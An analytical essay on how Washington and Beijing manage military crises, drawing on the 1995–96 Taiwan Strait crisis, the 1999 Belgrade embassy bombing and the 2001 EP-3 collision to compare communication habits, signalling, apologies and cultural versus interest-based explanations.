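In the imagined collision between the American destroyer and the Chinese frigate, rules for encounters should help most before the ships touch, because both captains know how to signal and keep clear. If the ships collide anyway, the rules give investigators a common standard for judging who manoeuvred badly, but not for deciding whether the destroyer should have been there.

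In the first hour, an American officer could use a defence hotline to say that the collision was an accident, ask about missing sailors and explain that the next ship is coming to rescue people. A link between the regional commanders, who control the forces nearby, could help them keep other ships and aircraft away. Wu doubts a military hotline would achieve this much, because PLA officers would either say little without their leaders' approval or have no authority to talk to the Americans at all.

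Defence talks happen too rarely to help in the first hours of a crisis, so they can only help beforehand. In the annual Defense Policy Coordination Talks, the two sides discuss security problems and plan the year's exchanges. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, they discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. In the commentary by Hsiao and colleagues, Joel Wuthnow says participants in the maritime meetings have tended to dwell on the other side's wrongdoing. Beijing suspended both sets of talks in 2022.

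### A problem to solve

American leaders generally see crises as exceptional and unwelcome events, forced on them by circumstances or by another country's aggression. In Swaine's account, they expect to negotiate and often to compromise. Ideally, they want to finish with an explicit understanding of each side's rights and responsibilities.

The Quincy Institute adds that Americans tend to treat each crisis separately and pay little attention to history. After the collision, American officials would probably ask how many sailors were missing and what would get both ships home. Chinese officials might also think of the Chinese pilot who died in 2001, or of the gunboats that foreign powers sent to China in the nineteenth century. The Americans might then offer compensation and not understand why it hadn't ended the matter.

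Leaving history out can keep old grievances from blocking a practical settlement, but it also makes distinctions that matter to Beijing easier to miss. For example, Chinese leaders regard "white hulls", meaning coast guard and maritime militia vessels, as less provocative than the navy's "grey hulls". Americans tend to judge a ship by what it does, regardless of which service it belongs to. If a Chinese coast guard ship blocked the damaged destroyer, Beijing might think it had chosen a mild response, while Washington would see only a Chinese ship in the way.

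### The call between presidents

American crisis managers often think an early conversation between the two presidents can settle a crisis quickly. They have good reason to want one, since only the presidents can commit their whole governments.

Beijing usually wants to decide how a crisis began before it responds. The Quincy Institute warns that proposing a call before then can push China's president into an unnecessarily rigid and accusing position, because he has to defend his nationalist credentials.

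Suppose the American president phones six hours after the collision, when Xi Jinping's advisers still don't know which ship turned. Blaming the Americans is safer for Xi at home than accepting that it was an accident. If he accepts that and later learns that the destroyer was at fault, he will look as if the Americans fooled him, whereas if he wrongly blames them, he has at least stood up for China. Once he has accused them, though, Chinese diplomats can't easily take a softer position.

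Chinese officials seem to have worried about something like this in 1999, when President Clinton tried to phone President Jiang Zemin after the embassy bombing. According to Wu Baiyi, whose account Swaine reports, they delayed direct contact because they feared a "negative conversation" that would end in an impasse. Washington took the delay as a hostile signal.

A public statement can do similar damage. The day after the aircraft collision of 2001, before Beijing had settled its approach, President George W. Bush publicly called for the prompt return of the American crew and aircraft. Wu argues that the statement moved the dispute from diplomats to presidents and forced Jiang to respond. Jiang then demanded an apology and an immediate end to all American surveillance flights near China's coast.

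Wu thinks the result would have been quite different if Bush had contacted Jiang privately. This view is a little more favourable to early contact between leaders than the Quincy Institute's warning, but both could be right if much of the harm comes from having to take a position in public. Contact one level below the leaders may be safer still. In March 1996, before Washington decided to send aircraft carriers towards Taiwan, Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, spent a day talking with a visiting Chinese deputy foreign minister. Wu credits such communication with reducing the risk of misjudgement.

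### Why silence looks hostile

American leaders regard direct and timely communication as part of managing a crisis well, so a government that doesn't answer seems to them to be refusing to manage it. They may also assume that the Chinese government is better coordinated than it is. Some American analysts see a broader habit of mirror-imaging, in which people interpret a signal as if they had sent it themselves. If the White House stopped taking calls from Beijing, it would probably be doing so on purpose, so American leaders may assume that Beijing's silence is also deliberate.

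Fear for people's safety makes waiting harder. In 2001 China was holding 24 American crew members after a collision. According to Wu, Bush did nothing at first because he thought the collision was an accident and expected China to release the crew within a day. When China had not released them and American diplomats still had not seen them, he began to worry that they might become hostages. He then complained publicly that China had not responded promptly.

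Wu thinks the Chinese Foreign Ministry could have taken the embassy's calls sooner, if only to report on the crew, and stated its official position later. Washington could make this easier by first asking only for facts that a duty officer can give.

American officials can also misread Beijing when it does speak. The Quincy Institute finds that they may dismiss early Chinese warnings, and even deadlines, as bluffs if no military moves accompany them. In 1950, China entered the Korean War after Washington disregarded its warnings not to cross the 38th parallel. Washington disregarded them partly because they came by word of mouth through an Indian ambassador whom senior American officials did not trust.

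### Threats and limited force

American leaders usually see themselves as cautious in a crisis, firm when they have to be, and respectful of international law. But Swaine finds that the United States has generally used or threatened force in political-military crises more often than any other country, including China. That may be partly because it has allies and commitments in so many places, but its leaders have also often regarded threats, and even limited force, as indispensable for ending a crisis successfully.

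American leaders have mostly used force against much weaker countries, but they have threatened strong and weak countries alike, and several of their nuclear threats were against China. Swaine traces their confidence largely to "escalation dominance", the belief that the United States would have the advantage at every higher level of violence, so an opponent would gain nothing by escalating. American leaders also trust their intelligence, their communications and their control over their own forces.

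American leaders apparently believe that unwanted wars often start because a government showed too little resolve early on. This belief has at times led them to escalate dramatically when they could have moved step by step, which goes against the third of the eight principles.

American officials have disagreed about what kind of dramatic step to take. Some have preferred bluffs and even nuclear threats, because they trusted American nuclear superiority and worried that civilians could lose control of conventional forces sent as a signal. Others have wanted to avoid both and use conventional force, sometimes to present the opponent with a fait accompli.

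The American analyst Abram Shulsky argues that large escalations are especially necessary with China because its leaders see smaller threats and deployments as ordinary tools of crisis management and are not deterred by them. Chinese scholars completely reject this view and point to the greater restraint in Chinese thinking today. An American president who followed Shulsky's advice would also have trouble learning whether a smaller step would have worked.

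Washington has been much more careful about fighting a capable opponent, and since the Korean War it has strongly emphasized avoiding direct conflict with China. This caution is reassuring, but if Washington makes strong threats and then hesitates, Beijing may conclude that the threats are empty. Some Chinese observers already thought in 2004 that the United States would be fairly easy to deter over Taiwan.

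Much of this evidence comes from a time when American forces were much stronger than China's, so American leaders may be less confident now. But the Quincy Institute's 2026 manual reports that each side tends to believe it can control escalation in some high-stakes crises, because it thinks it has the stronger will or stronger forces.

### Warships as messages

The American military prefers to move important forces into place quickly because ships are slow. If a president waits a week for diplomacy, the nearest carrier may still be several days away.

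Washington also moves ships to send a message. Clinton's defence secretary, William Perry, later wrote that the administration had expected the 1996 Taiwan crisis to end peacefully. It sent two carrier groups anyway, because it thought Beijing misunderstood how seriously Washington took the matter and because it wanted to reassure other countries in the region. Wu concludes that the main purpose was to display American power, and that the deployment led Beijing to speed up its military modernisation and missile build-up opposite Taiwan.

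American leaders often seem to assume they can adjust such a message finely and that the other side will notice. In 1996 the second carrier group never came close to Taiwan, apparently because Washington wanted to limit the damage to relations with China. Swaine says it is unclear whether Beijing understood the distinction.

In 2001 the Pentagon ordered three destroyers on their way home from the Gulf to move closer to Hainan. The order reminded the Chinese of foreign gunboats. The White House corrected the move within days by withdrawing the ships, and it turned down a proposal to send a carrier group.

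Using ships this way is risky with China in particular. The Quincy Institute finds that Chinese leaders tend to treat American military movements as the most deliberate and credible signals, and may discount what American diplomats tell them. After the imagined collision, an ambassador could say that Washington wanted a quick settlement while a carrier sailed towards the reef as a precaution. Beijing would probably give more weight to the carrier's movement than to the ambassador's assurance.

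### Xia Liping's argument

Xia Liping, a Chinese contributor to the Carnegie–CFISS book, argues that Washington often manages crises to win them. In Swaine's summary of the argument, Washington tries to extract the largest concession it can from a small or medium-sized country while making the smallest one itself. With a nuclear power, it still wants to win, but it keeps the danger within limits both sides can tolerate and aims to settle the crisis on American terms without using force.

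Washington's first position in 2001 fits this description. It demanded the return of the crew and the aircraft, told China not to board the plane, and expressed no regret. The ending fits less well, because the Americans eventually said they were "very sorry", which they had at first refused to say.

A government determined to win has less reason to follow the eight principles. But Xia's account of how Washington treats a nuclear power sounds much like the Chinese idea of "fighting without breaking".

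### Do safety rules help the US Navy?

Beijing's main objection to American safety rules is that they favor the United States. American ships and aircraft regularly operate near China, while Chinese forces seldom patrol off California. Each American patrol risks a collision, which gives Washington a reason to limit the patrols. If rules and hotlines make the patrols safer, Washington can run more of them. Hsiao reports that Beijing believes these mechanisms would make it easier for the US military to increase its presence.

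The objection is stronger if Beijing wants the patrols to feel dangerous. Hsiao describes a heightened sense of risk as one of the tools China uses to influence its opponents. From that point of view, Washington is asking China to give up a source of pressure and offering little in return.

Americans reply that the patrols will continue with or without new rules. In 2001 Washington called its flight routine and insisted on its right to operate in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. If the patrols continue regardless, refusing safety rules only makes an accident more likely, and the accident could kill Chinese sailors too. Wuthnow notes that some Chinese scholars also worry about an accidental conflict.

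The disagreement depends partly on whether danger deters American patrols. If Washington would cancel some patrols because of the risk, Beijing gives up a deterrent by agreeing to the rules, but if Washington would send them anyway, both sides gain from making them safer. Hsiao reports Beijing's belief but does not test whether it is correct.

### What the current administration has said

The Trump administration at first emphasised deterrence more than crisis communication. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore. *Hegseth Outlines U.S. Vision for Indo-Pacific, Addresses China Threat*, a Pentagon news report by Olay, lists re-establishing deterrence among his priorities. Beijing accused him of "vilifying" China. That November, Hegseth announced that the two governments had agreed to restart military communication,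 according to *The Indo-Pacific's Position in US Defense Priorities* by the law firm Steptoe.

The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 has a milder tone. Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026) reports that it calls for deterrence "through strength, not confrontation", though it also tells the Pentagon to keep a favourable balance of military power in the region. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* notes that one of the first steps the strategy lists on China is a wider range of communication with the PLA. The stated aims are strategic stability, de-escalation and "deconfliction" (keeping the two forces out of each other's way).

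Hegseth returned to Singapore in May 2026 and spoke of "rightful alarm" at China's military build-up, but said Washington wanted a "stable equilibrium" in Asia, according to The Jakarta Post's *Pentagon chief says US seeks stable equilibrium with China in Asia* (2026). He also said American officials were meeting their Chinese counterparts more often. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel in the Chinese delegation, told reporters that the tone was much better than the year before and credited Trump's visit to China, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. China's defence minister stayed away for the second year running.

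More meetings followed. In September, the month the two governments agreed on the AI incident channel, the Chinese news site China.com reported that the commander of the PLA's Eastern Theatre and the American commander in the Pacific had held their first bilateral meeting, in Canada. On 2 and 3 November, the two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington.

The two governments described the November meeting differently. The American account, published in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), mentions practical measures, additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. The Chinese spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) also mentioned communication and avoiding miscalculation, but put more weight on carrying out what the two presidents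 had agreed. This fits Wuthnow's observation that American negotiators often value concrete steps while Chinese negotiators focus on principles.

Later that month, officers met in Shanghai and reviewed how the two sides had carried out the rules for air and sea encounters over the past year, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

Nearly all of these contacts are between defence officials. The Quincy Institute criticises both governments for concentrating on military procedures and almost entirely leaving out civilians from other departments. It also recommends a "non-conversation" channel, in which one or two trusted people on each side, ideally former officials, could explain what a signal meant without committing their governments. Washington and Beijing have had such a channel before, and it significantly improved communication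 when relations were tense, but they did not have one as of August 2026.

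## How did the two approaches meet in real crises?

Since the Cold War, the best-documented confrontations between the United States and China have been the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96, the embassy bombing of 1999 and the aircraft collision of 2001. The two governments communicated best in the Taiwan crisis, although that was the one that came closest to fighting. Each had planned its own military moves, so each could tell the other where it would stop. The bombing and the collision surprised both governments, which then spent much of their time arguing about an apology.

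### The Taiwan Strait, 1995–96

In May 1995 the Clinton administration agreed to let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit Cornell University, where he had studied. This reversed Secretary of State Warren Christopher's commitment to refuse him a visa. Beijing broke off talks with Washington, recalled its ambassador and held missile tests and exercises that summer. In March 1996, as Taiwan prepared for its first direct presidential election, the PLA fired missiles into the sea off Keelung and Kaohsiung, two of the island's main ports. Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area.

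Beijing saw the crisis as a broken promise that encouraged Taiwan to seek independence, while Washington saw it as China using its forces to intimidate Taiwan. American law requires the United States to maintain the capacity to resist force against the island.

Washington's quiet response to the 1995 exercises may have misled Beijing. Wu reports a suggestion that the Clinton administration was annoyed with Taiwan for pushing so hard for Lee's visit and thought the exercises might teach Taipei a lesson. If so, Beijing had some reason to expect another mild response in 1996.

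By March, American officials worried that China would attack Taiwan or one of the small islands Taiwan held near the mainland. Chinese officials worried that the carriers would sail into the Taiwan Strait and interrupt the exercises.

Both governments tried to calm these fears. Beijing announced the date, place and nature of each exercise, and Foreign Minister Qian Qichen said publicly that people in Taiwan had no reason to panic. Chinese officials privately assured Washington that the exercises would not go beyond Pingtan, an island China already controlled. Washington told Beijing that the carriers would stay out of the strait, according to a senior PLA officer whom Wu interviewed. General John Shalikashvili, the top American officer, told reporters that he did not expect a serious conflict.

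Wu gives China's openness much of the credit for keeping the crisis under control. But while announcing the missile tests reassured Washington that no invasion was coming, it also threatened Taiwan's voters by telling them where the missiles would land.

Washington also had to keep Taiwan from making things worse. At a meeting in New York, American officials told the head of Taiwan's National Security Council that Taiwan could depend on American support but should avoid provocative exercises. Under this pressure, Taiwan postponed a live-fire exercise on Matsu.

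Both governments therefore followed several of the eight principles. They kept talking, pursued limited aims and left each other room to stop. Firing missiles near ports and sending two carrier groups were harder to reconcile with the advice to escalate slowly. Both governments also did badly at anticipating unintended consequences, as became clear in the following years.

### Two opposite lessons from 1996

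William Perry, Clinton's defence secretary, thought the carriers had "straightened out the misunderstanding" in Beijing about American resolve. According to the Quincy Institute, many outside observers thought the carriers had forced Beijing to cut its exercises short. Many Chinese reject this and say the PLA completed everything it had planned.

In *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises*, Zhang Tuosheng draws almost the opposite lesson to Perry's. In Zhang's account, the Americans came away with a new understanding of how sensitive Taiwan was. The exercises also checked Taiwan's attempt to win more diplomatic recognition. This is the main evidence for the Chinese view that force worked in 1996.

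The evidence on whether the exercises worked is mixed. One aim was to reduce public support for Lee, but he won the election. Washington may well have become more careful about Taiwan afterwards, but it also sold the island more weapons, strengthened its security cooperation with Japan and sought missile defences in the region.

Many Chinese also thought Beijing had looked weak because it could not keep the carriers away. The PLA built up its forces after the crisis partly to deter the United States from intervening again. The Chinese therefore drew two lessons from the crisis, that force had worked and that China needed a stronger military.

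These lessons could make another Taiwan crisis more dangerous. If leaders on each side believe their own show of force taught the other a lesson, both have a reason to begin the next crisis with a larger display of force.

### The embassy bombing, 1999

On 8 May 1999 two American B-2 bombers dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than twenty staff. American officials said the planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office but had picked the wrong building.

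The Chinese leaders who met that morning believed the attack was deliberate. They suspected "rogue elements" in the American armed forces and intelligence agencies. They already saw NATO's war as a violation of Yugoslavia's sovereignty and worried that the United States might one day attack China in a similar way, citing the treatment of minorities in Xinjiang. Wu thinks they reached their conclusion too quickly and should have waited for an investigation.

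The leaders were also in a weak position to argue for a mild response. President Jiang Zemin had promoted a partnership with Washington, and Premier Zhu Rongji had returned from the United States a month earlier without the trade agreement he wanted. After the bombing, both had to show they could be tough.

American officials saw the bombing as a terrible mistake in a war that they intended to continue, so their early apologies came with arguments for the war. The American ambassador, James Sasser, apologised on the first morning, but officials in Washington, where it was night, said nothing for hours afterwards. President Clinton later told reporters that the bombing was a "tragic mistake" and offered "regrets and condolences". He then defended the air campaign and blamed Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, for the violence in Kosovo.

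Secretary of State Madeleine Albright took a letter to the Chinese embassy that evening. It expressed deep regret but said that NATO's mission would continue, according to USINFO's *Albright Apologizes for Accidental Bombing of China Embassy* (1999), an American government release. Chinese officials were looking for evidence that Washington took the deaths seriously but received a justification for more bombing.

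The word "regret" was a problem too. Someone can regret an event without having caused it, but Wu explains that the Chinese word for "apology" is more formal and implies that the speaker accepts responsibility.

On 9 May Clinton wrote to Jiang and used the word "apologies". He also tried to phone, but the Chinese declined to arrange the call. In *Sino-American Crisis Management and the U.S.-Japan Alliance*, Swaine suggests a more practical reason besides the fear of an impasse: the two governments had no clear working procedures for the hotline.

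The next day Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan gave Sasser four demands: an open and official apology, a thorough investigation, prompt publication of the results, and severe punishment for those responsible. That day Clinton said at a public event, "I apologize, I regret this." American missions in China lowered their flags on 12 May, and Clinton signed a book of condolence at the White House on 13 May. Jiang took his call on 14 May.

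Clinton had already apologised in writing before he received the demands. The main change on 10 May was that he apologised in public, where Chinese leaders could point to it. But the Chinese media did not report the early American apologies until 11 May, so for three days most people in China probably did not know that the Americans had apologised. Wu thinks the government considered the apologies inadequate.

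Wu also argues that China might have reacted very differently if Clinton had promptly apologised, promised an investigation and offered compensation. A quicker apology from Clinton would probably have helped, but it might not have changed much in the first two days, because Sasser had apologised within hours and China's leaders believed the attack was deliberate.

Meanwhile, protesters damaged the American embassy in Beijing and burned the consul general's residence in Chengdu. The Quincy Institute says Beijing orchestrated attacks on American diplomatic buildings. In Wu's account, the leaders allowed the protests but did not expect them to grow so large. Officials put students on buses, partly to keep them from marching through the streets and attracting laid-off workers. On 9 May Vice President Hu Jintao appealed on television for calm. The use of buses is consistent with either account,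 but Hu's appeal suggests the leaders were worried about losing control.

By the standard of the eight principles, both governments moralised too much, and Beijing closed its most direct channel for five days. But Beijing's demands were limited, and it eventually settled without getting everything it had asked for. It never accepted the American explanation but did not press for another. Zhang says tensions eased after Washington apologised repeatedly and paid compensation.

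Beijing learned to prevent mass protests and did so two years later. Trust suffered lasting damage, since many Chinese still believe that the United States bombed the embassy on purpose.

### The aircraft collision, 2001

The collision followed months of warnings. In the second half of 2000, American surveillance aircraft were flying about 50 miles from China's coast four or five times a week. Chinese officers had complained in May that the flights came too close, and the Americans answered that their aircraft were in international airspace. From December the PLA intercepted the flights more aggressively, and Washington protested twice, but neither side changed what it was doing.

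On 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission at a Chinese military airfield, and China detained its 24 crew members for 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001).

Chinese leaders quickly concluded that the collision was an accident and that they should resolve the matter soon. Secretary of State Colin Powell also insisted on the word "accident", because he thought the Chinese had not meant to bring the plane down. So both governments privately agreed that the other side had not acted on purpose, the question that had caused the most trouble in 1999. They still disagreed about who was responsible.

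At the first meeting, about twelve hours after the collision, Assistant Foreign Minister Zhou Wenzhong told the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, that the EP-3 had turned suddenly and hit the fighter. Prueher, a former naval aviator, replied that a slower plane could not have overtaken a faster one. "Physics does not work that way," he said, according to ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an oral history by Darryl Johnson, a State Department official who worked on the crisis.

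Three days later Foreign Minister Tang told Prueher that this was an important political and diplomatic matter, not a technical one, as he recalls in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (Tang, 2009). In Tang's view, an American military plane had been spying on China, a Chinese pilot was dead and the American plane had then landed on a Chinese base. A better account of which plane turned would not have removed these grievances.

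The American account of the collision is probably nearer the truth. The Quincy Institute blames a dangerous manoeuvre by the Chinese pilot. Wu does not take a side, but notes that Chinese officials stopped focusing on the cause once negotiations began, which raises doubts about what the PLA had told them.

### Eleven days of bargaining

Accounts by Wu and Tang show how the positions moved:

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
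|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Pacific Command asks for the crew and plane and does not mention the Chinese pilot | Zhou blames the United States and asks for an explanation |
| 2 April | Bush publicly calls for the crew's "prompt and safe return" | Zhou demands an apology |
| 3 April | Bush warns that the accident could damage relations | Jiang demands an apology and an end to surveillance flights near China |
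| 4 April | Powell expresses regret over the pilot in a letter and in public | Tang says the crew can leave if Washington apologises |
| 5 April | Bush expresses regret | Jiang still wants an apology but calls for a solution that helps relations |
| 6–9 April | Negotiators move from "regret" to "sorry" and then to "very sorry" | Negotiators want an apology for the pilot's death and the landing |
| 11 April | Prueher delivers the letter | Beijing accepts it |

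The first public demands did harm because neither government had worked out its position. Pacific Command issued its statement during the night in Washington, before officials there had agreed on a policy. It even asked China to help repair the plane. After that, the two governments could no longer settle the matter quietly.

Prueher had been more conciliatory in private. By Tang's own account, Prueher said at the first meeting that the Americans were willing to express regret for the loss of the pilot and to help search for him. Powell and Bush did not say this publicly until 4 and 5 April. If they had said it on the first day, Beijing would still have wanted an apology but would have had less reason to complain that Washington cared only about its own people.

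According to USINFO's *White House Report on China, Wednesday, April 4, 2001* (2001), the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, was still saying on 4 April that "the United States did nothing wrong". The Chinese leadership had meanwhile adopted the formula "you apologise, we release the crew" (*ni daoqian, wo fang ren*) and left the plane and the surveillance flights for later. Zhang credits this separation of the crew from the aircraft with resolving the crisis. It is also a good example of the seventh principle, dividing a large dispute into smaller ones.

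Johnson tried to speed things up by calling in He Yafei, the second-ranking diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Washington, for a meeting without note-takers. Johnson said the United States had nothing to apologise for. He Yafei answered that China had suffered insults since the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, and that Washington had also called the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade an accident. Johnson replied that the United States had been at fault in Belgrade, had said so and had paid to rebuild the embassy, but was not at fault this time.

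The two men made more progress when Johnson brought up timing. He said a settlement within a week could look like a success for both governments, but that every extra day would hurt because some American media were already calling the crew hostages.

Johnson's account also shows how easily officials can misjudge the other government. He thought the process almost stopped when Jiang left for Latin America because the Chinese leadership had delegated nothing. But Tang remembers Jiang putting Hu Jintao in charge before leaving on 4 April. The next day, Zhou and Prueher worked out a five-step plan that led to the settlement.

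Johnson similarly took the delay in seeing the crew as a sign that the PLA did not feel bound by the Foreign Ministry's promises. But in Wu's account, Zhou promised on 2 April that American officials could see the crew the following evening, and they did. Johnson may have remembered an earlier promise, or Washington may have misunderstood the date.

### The letter of two sorries

Prueher (2001) used the words "very sorry" twice in *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang*. He asked Tang to tell the Chinese people and Wang Wei's family "that we are very sorry for their loss". He then said the Americans were very sorry that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without "verbal clearance".

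The first "very sorry" could be an apology, but people also say it to a grieving family when they have done nothing wrong. The second comes closer to admitting fault because it is about something the American crew did. But the letter also said the crew had followed international emergency procedures, so it did not concede that they should have acted differently.

In the letter, Washington avoided saying who had caused the collision by stating that the full picture was still unclear. It called the event a "tragic incident", although Powell had insisted on "accident". It also set a meeting for 18 April to discuss the causes of the collision, ways to prevent another one and the return of the plane. Washington acknowledged that Beijing would raise the surveillance flights at the meeting, but promised nothing about them.

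Each government could then tell its public what it needed to hear. American officials said they had expressed sorrow without apologising. Some commentators thought the letter had gone too far, but Johnson thought the tone was "really not apologetic". He later remembered the second "very sorry" as being about the Chinese base not receiving the plane's distress call. In the letter, it is about the American plane landing without clearance, which is less flattering to the Americans.

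In China, officials presented the letter as a response to their demand for an apology, but not as the end of the matter. The Chinese news site Sina reported that when Tang received it, he said the United States must still take full responsibility and stop its surveillance flights. After the April meeting, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still said in *Sino-US negotiation on the Air-collision Incident* (2001) that the American plane had "rammed into and destroyed" the Chinese fighter.

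The crew left China on 12 April, but the Americans needed several more months to recover the plane. The surveillance flights resumed almost immediately. The letter had settled nothing about them, although they were the issue most likely to cause another collision.

The letter still succeeded in giving both governments a way to back down, as the sixth principle advises. More precise wording would have forced one of them to give up its account of the collision. *25 years ago today, a mid-air collision sparked an 11-day U.S.-China standoff* (2026), from the Connecticut public broadcaster CPTV, reported that the two countries still tell very different stories about what happened.

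Johnson says that Bush and his new foreign policy team saw the outcome as a success. Zhang says that China significantly strengthened its coordination in crises after the bombing and the collision. Wu thinks Beijing should have released the crew early and kept only the plane while the two sides negotiated. China would have lost its strongest leverage for an apology, but Americans would have had much less reason to be angry.

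### Suspending talks as a protest

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beijing responded by suspending annual defence policy talks, talks on dangerous encounters at sea and in the air, and a proposed dialogue between the commanders of the two countries' forces in the region. In the commentary by Hsiao and colleagues, Joel Wuthnow notes that politics had derailed military talks before, but the stakes were now higher.

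Beijing broke off talks in 1995 over Lee's visit, and in 1999 it suspended consultations on arms control, the spread of weapons and international security. Washington has also suspended contact. After the collision in 2001, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld largely stopped military exchanges with China, American officials refused to meet visiting Chinese scholars, and six congressional delegations cancelled their trips.

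Governments suspend talks because doing so shows the public that they are angry and is much less dangerous than moving ships. They can also resume the talks later without having lost anything irreplaceable. When one side wants a channel more than the other does, closing it puts pressure on that side. Washington has spent years telling Beijing how much it values military communication, which may make these talks an especially attractive target.

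Wu thinks such steps gave both governments leverage, but there is little evidence that they win concessions. Clinton apologised publicly a day after Beijing decided to suspend talks in 1999, but violent protests had also taken place by then, and he had already apologised in writing.

The governments have usually kept open the channel they needed to settle the immediate dispute. In 1999 Beijing cut off several sets of talks and declined Clinton's call, but Tang still met Sasser. In 2001 Prueher saw Chinese officials repeatedly while Washington cancelled other contacts. The talks Beijing suspended in 2022 were different because one of their main purposes was to prevent accidents. Suspending them in protest reduced safety when relations were already bad.

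### Which national traits appear

Beijing's habit of settling blame first is clear in 1999 and 2001 but much weaker in 1996. Beijing blamed Washington for Lee's visit but explained the limits of its exercises without waiting for the Americans to admit fault.

China's slowness also depended on the situation. Beijing was slow to speak after the bombing and the collision, when its leaders had to find out what had happened and agree on a response. It had planned the March 1996 exercises itself and announced them in advance. Washington was also slow in 1999, when the bombing was its own mistake and it was busy with a war.

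The picture of Americans as problem-solvers is only partly accurate. They sought direct contact in all three crises, but in 2001 they refused for eleven days to apologize, even though an apology would probably have brought their crew home. Washington had a reason to refuse, since an apology would have implied that the surveillance flights were wrong, but it was still standing on a symbolic principle.

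Beijing was more flexible than its language suggested. It first demanded that Washington accept full responsibility, apologise and end the surveillance flights, but it released the crew in exchange for a letter that did none of these things clearly. This supports Wu's point about firm principles and flexible terms.

The best evidence that Beijing looks for advantage in a crisis is from 1996, when it used missiles to influence politics in Taiwan and policy in Washington. In 1999 and 2001, it used Washington's need for a settlement to get an apology, or something close to one. But Washington did much the same in 2001, when it used the prospect of better relations to press for the crew's release.

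## Is the difference cultural, or does it follow from interests, power and institutions?

Culture probably explains part of how Chinese leaders talk in a crisis, but it explains much less well when they escalate. Escalation seems to depend more on whether territory is in dispute, how strong the opponent is, how secure the leaders feel at home and what their advisers have told them. Researchers have too few cases to say how much each of these matters.

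Beijing's habit of settling blame before it talks shows how the explanations differ. Each gives its own reason for the habit and its own forecast:

| Explanation | Why Beijing settles blame first | When the habit should weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Culture and memory | Leaders see conflict in moral terms and remember humiliation by foreign powers | Hardly ever, whoever leads China |
| Territory | Admitting fault could weaken a claim to land or sea | In disputes about something else |
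| Relative weakness | A weaker country needs moral arguments because it has fewer ships | As China grows stronger |
| Political survival | Leaders who fear rivals or the public need a foreigner to blame | When the leader is secure |
| Advice and information | Leaders do not yet know what happened | When agencies report quickly and honestly |

### Culture and historical memory

Kai He's *China's foreign policy crises after the Cold War* reviews the cultural explanations of China's crisis behaviour. Wang Jisi and Xu Hui, Chinese contributors to the Carnegie–CFISS book, trace that behaviour to China's long history and political tradition, including the maxim "just, advantageous, restrained". The American historian John Fairbank argued that Confucian culture made force a last resort. Johnston, in earlier work, found a tradition more willing to use force alongside the Confucian one and argued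 that it matters more in military crises. The American specialist Andrew Scobell thinks a "cult of defense" makes it easier for Chinese leaders to justify attacks.

Scholars have used Chinese culture to predict both restraint and aggression. Culture also changes slowly, while China's behaviour has varied a lot from one crisis to the next. Kai He points out that neither Jiang Zemin nor Hu Jintao was a revolutionary like Mao, and they probably held similar beliefs, yet each escalated some crises and gave way in others.

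Culture could still matter by shaping how leaders see their own people. Xi Jinping said in 2014 that the Chinese people have no gene for invasion. Johnston warns that such beliefs can be dangerous, citing research in social psychology. When people feel threatened, those who think their own group is unique, even uniquely peaceful, tend to feel less empathy for outsiders and to take a harder line. They see their own actions as forced on them and the other side's as aggressive. The same would apply to Americans who believe their country is exceptional, and Johnston thinks the danger may be greatest when leaders on both sides hold such beliefs in the same crisis.

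### Fourteen crises

Most research compares China only with the United States, so it can't show whether a trait is distinctively Chinese. Johnston used the International Crisis Behavior database to make a wider comparison. Most of China's crises in the database were about territory. They were most frequent in the 1950s, over Korea and Taiwan, and in the 1980s, over land and sea disputes with Vietnam. Violence was China's main response in 50 per cent of the crises in which the main threat was to territory, and in 33 per cent of the others.

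These percentages come from only fourteen crises. If they cover all fourteen, violence must have been the main response in four of the eight territorial crises and two of the six others. One more violent case among those six would have closed the gap. Even if territory made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large nearly half the time. Johnston warns that adding or removing a few cases could change the result.

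The data also end in 2007, and the last Chinese crisis they include is the Taiwan confrontation of 1995–96. The database does not count the embassy bombing or the aircraft collision as international crises. The figures are therefore mostly evidence about China under Mao and Deng Xiaoping. Johnston still expects Chinese leaders to be more willing to use coercion over territory, but he bases this partly on conversations with Chinese officials and analysts.

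India's crises, like China's, were often about territory. Johnston says this is common among new states trying to establish control of their borders, and among states whose nationalism centres on having been victims of colonialism. India is a democracy with its own cultural traditions, so neither Chinese culture nor one-party rule is needed to explain why so many of China's crises are territorial. Historical memory may be part of the reason, but India has such memories too.

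However, Johnston's older study of a broader set of disputes between 1949 and 1992, which Kai He cites, found that China tended to use more violence than India or the other major powers. A shared concern with territory can't explain this difference.

### Leaders who fear a loss

Kai He assumes that Chinese leaders, like other leaders, want above all to stay in power, and argues that the risks they take in a crisis depend on how safe they feel.

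The reasoning comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. Most people would take $500 for certain over a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing. But if they must either lose $500 for certain or toss a coin to lose $1,000 or nothing, most prefer to toss the coin. In both cases the coin toss is worth the same on average as the certain option, but people tend to be cautious about gains and to gamble when they face a loss.

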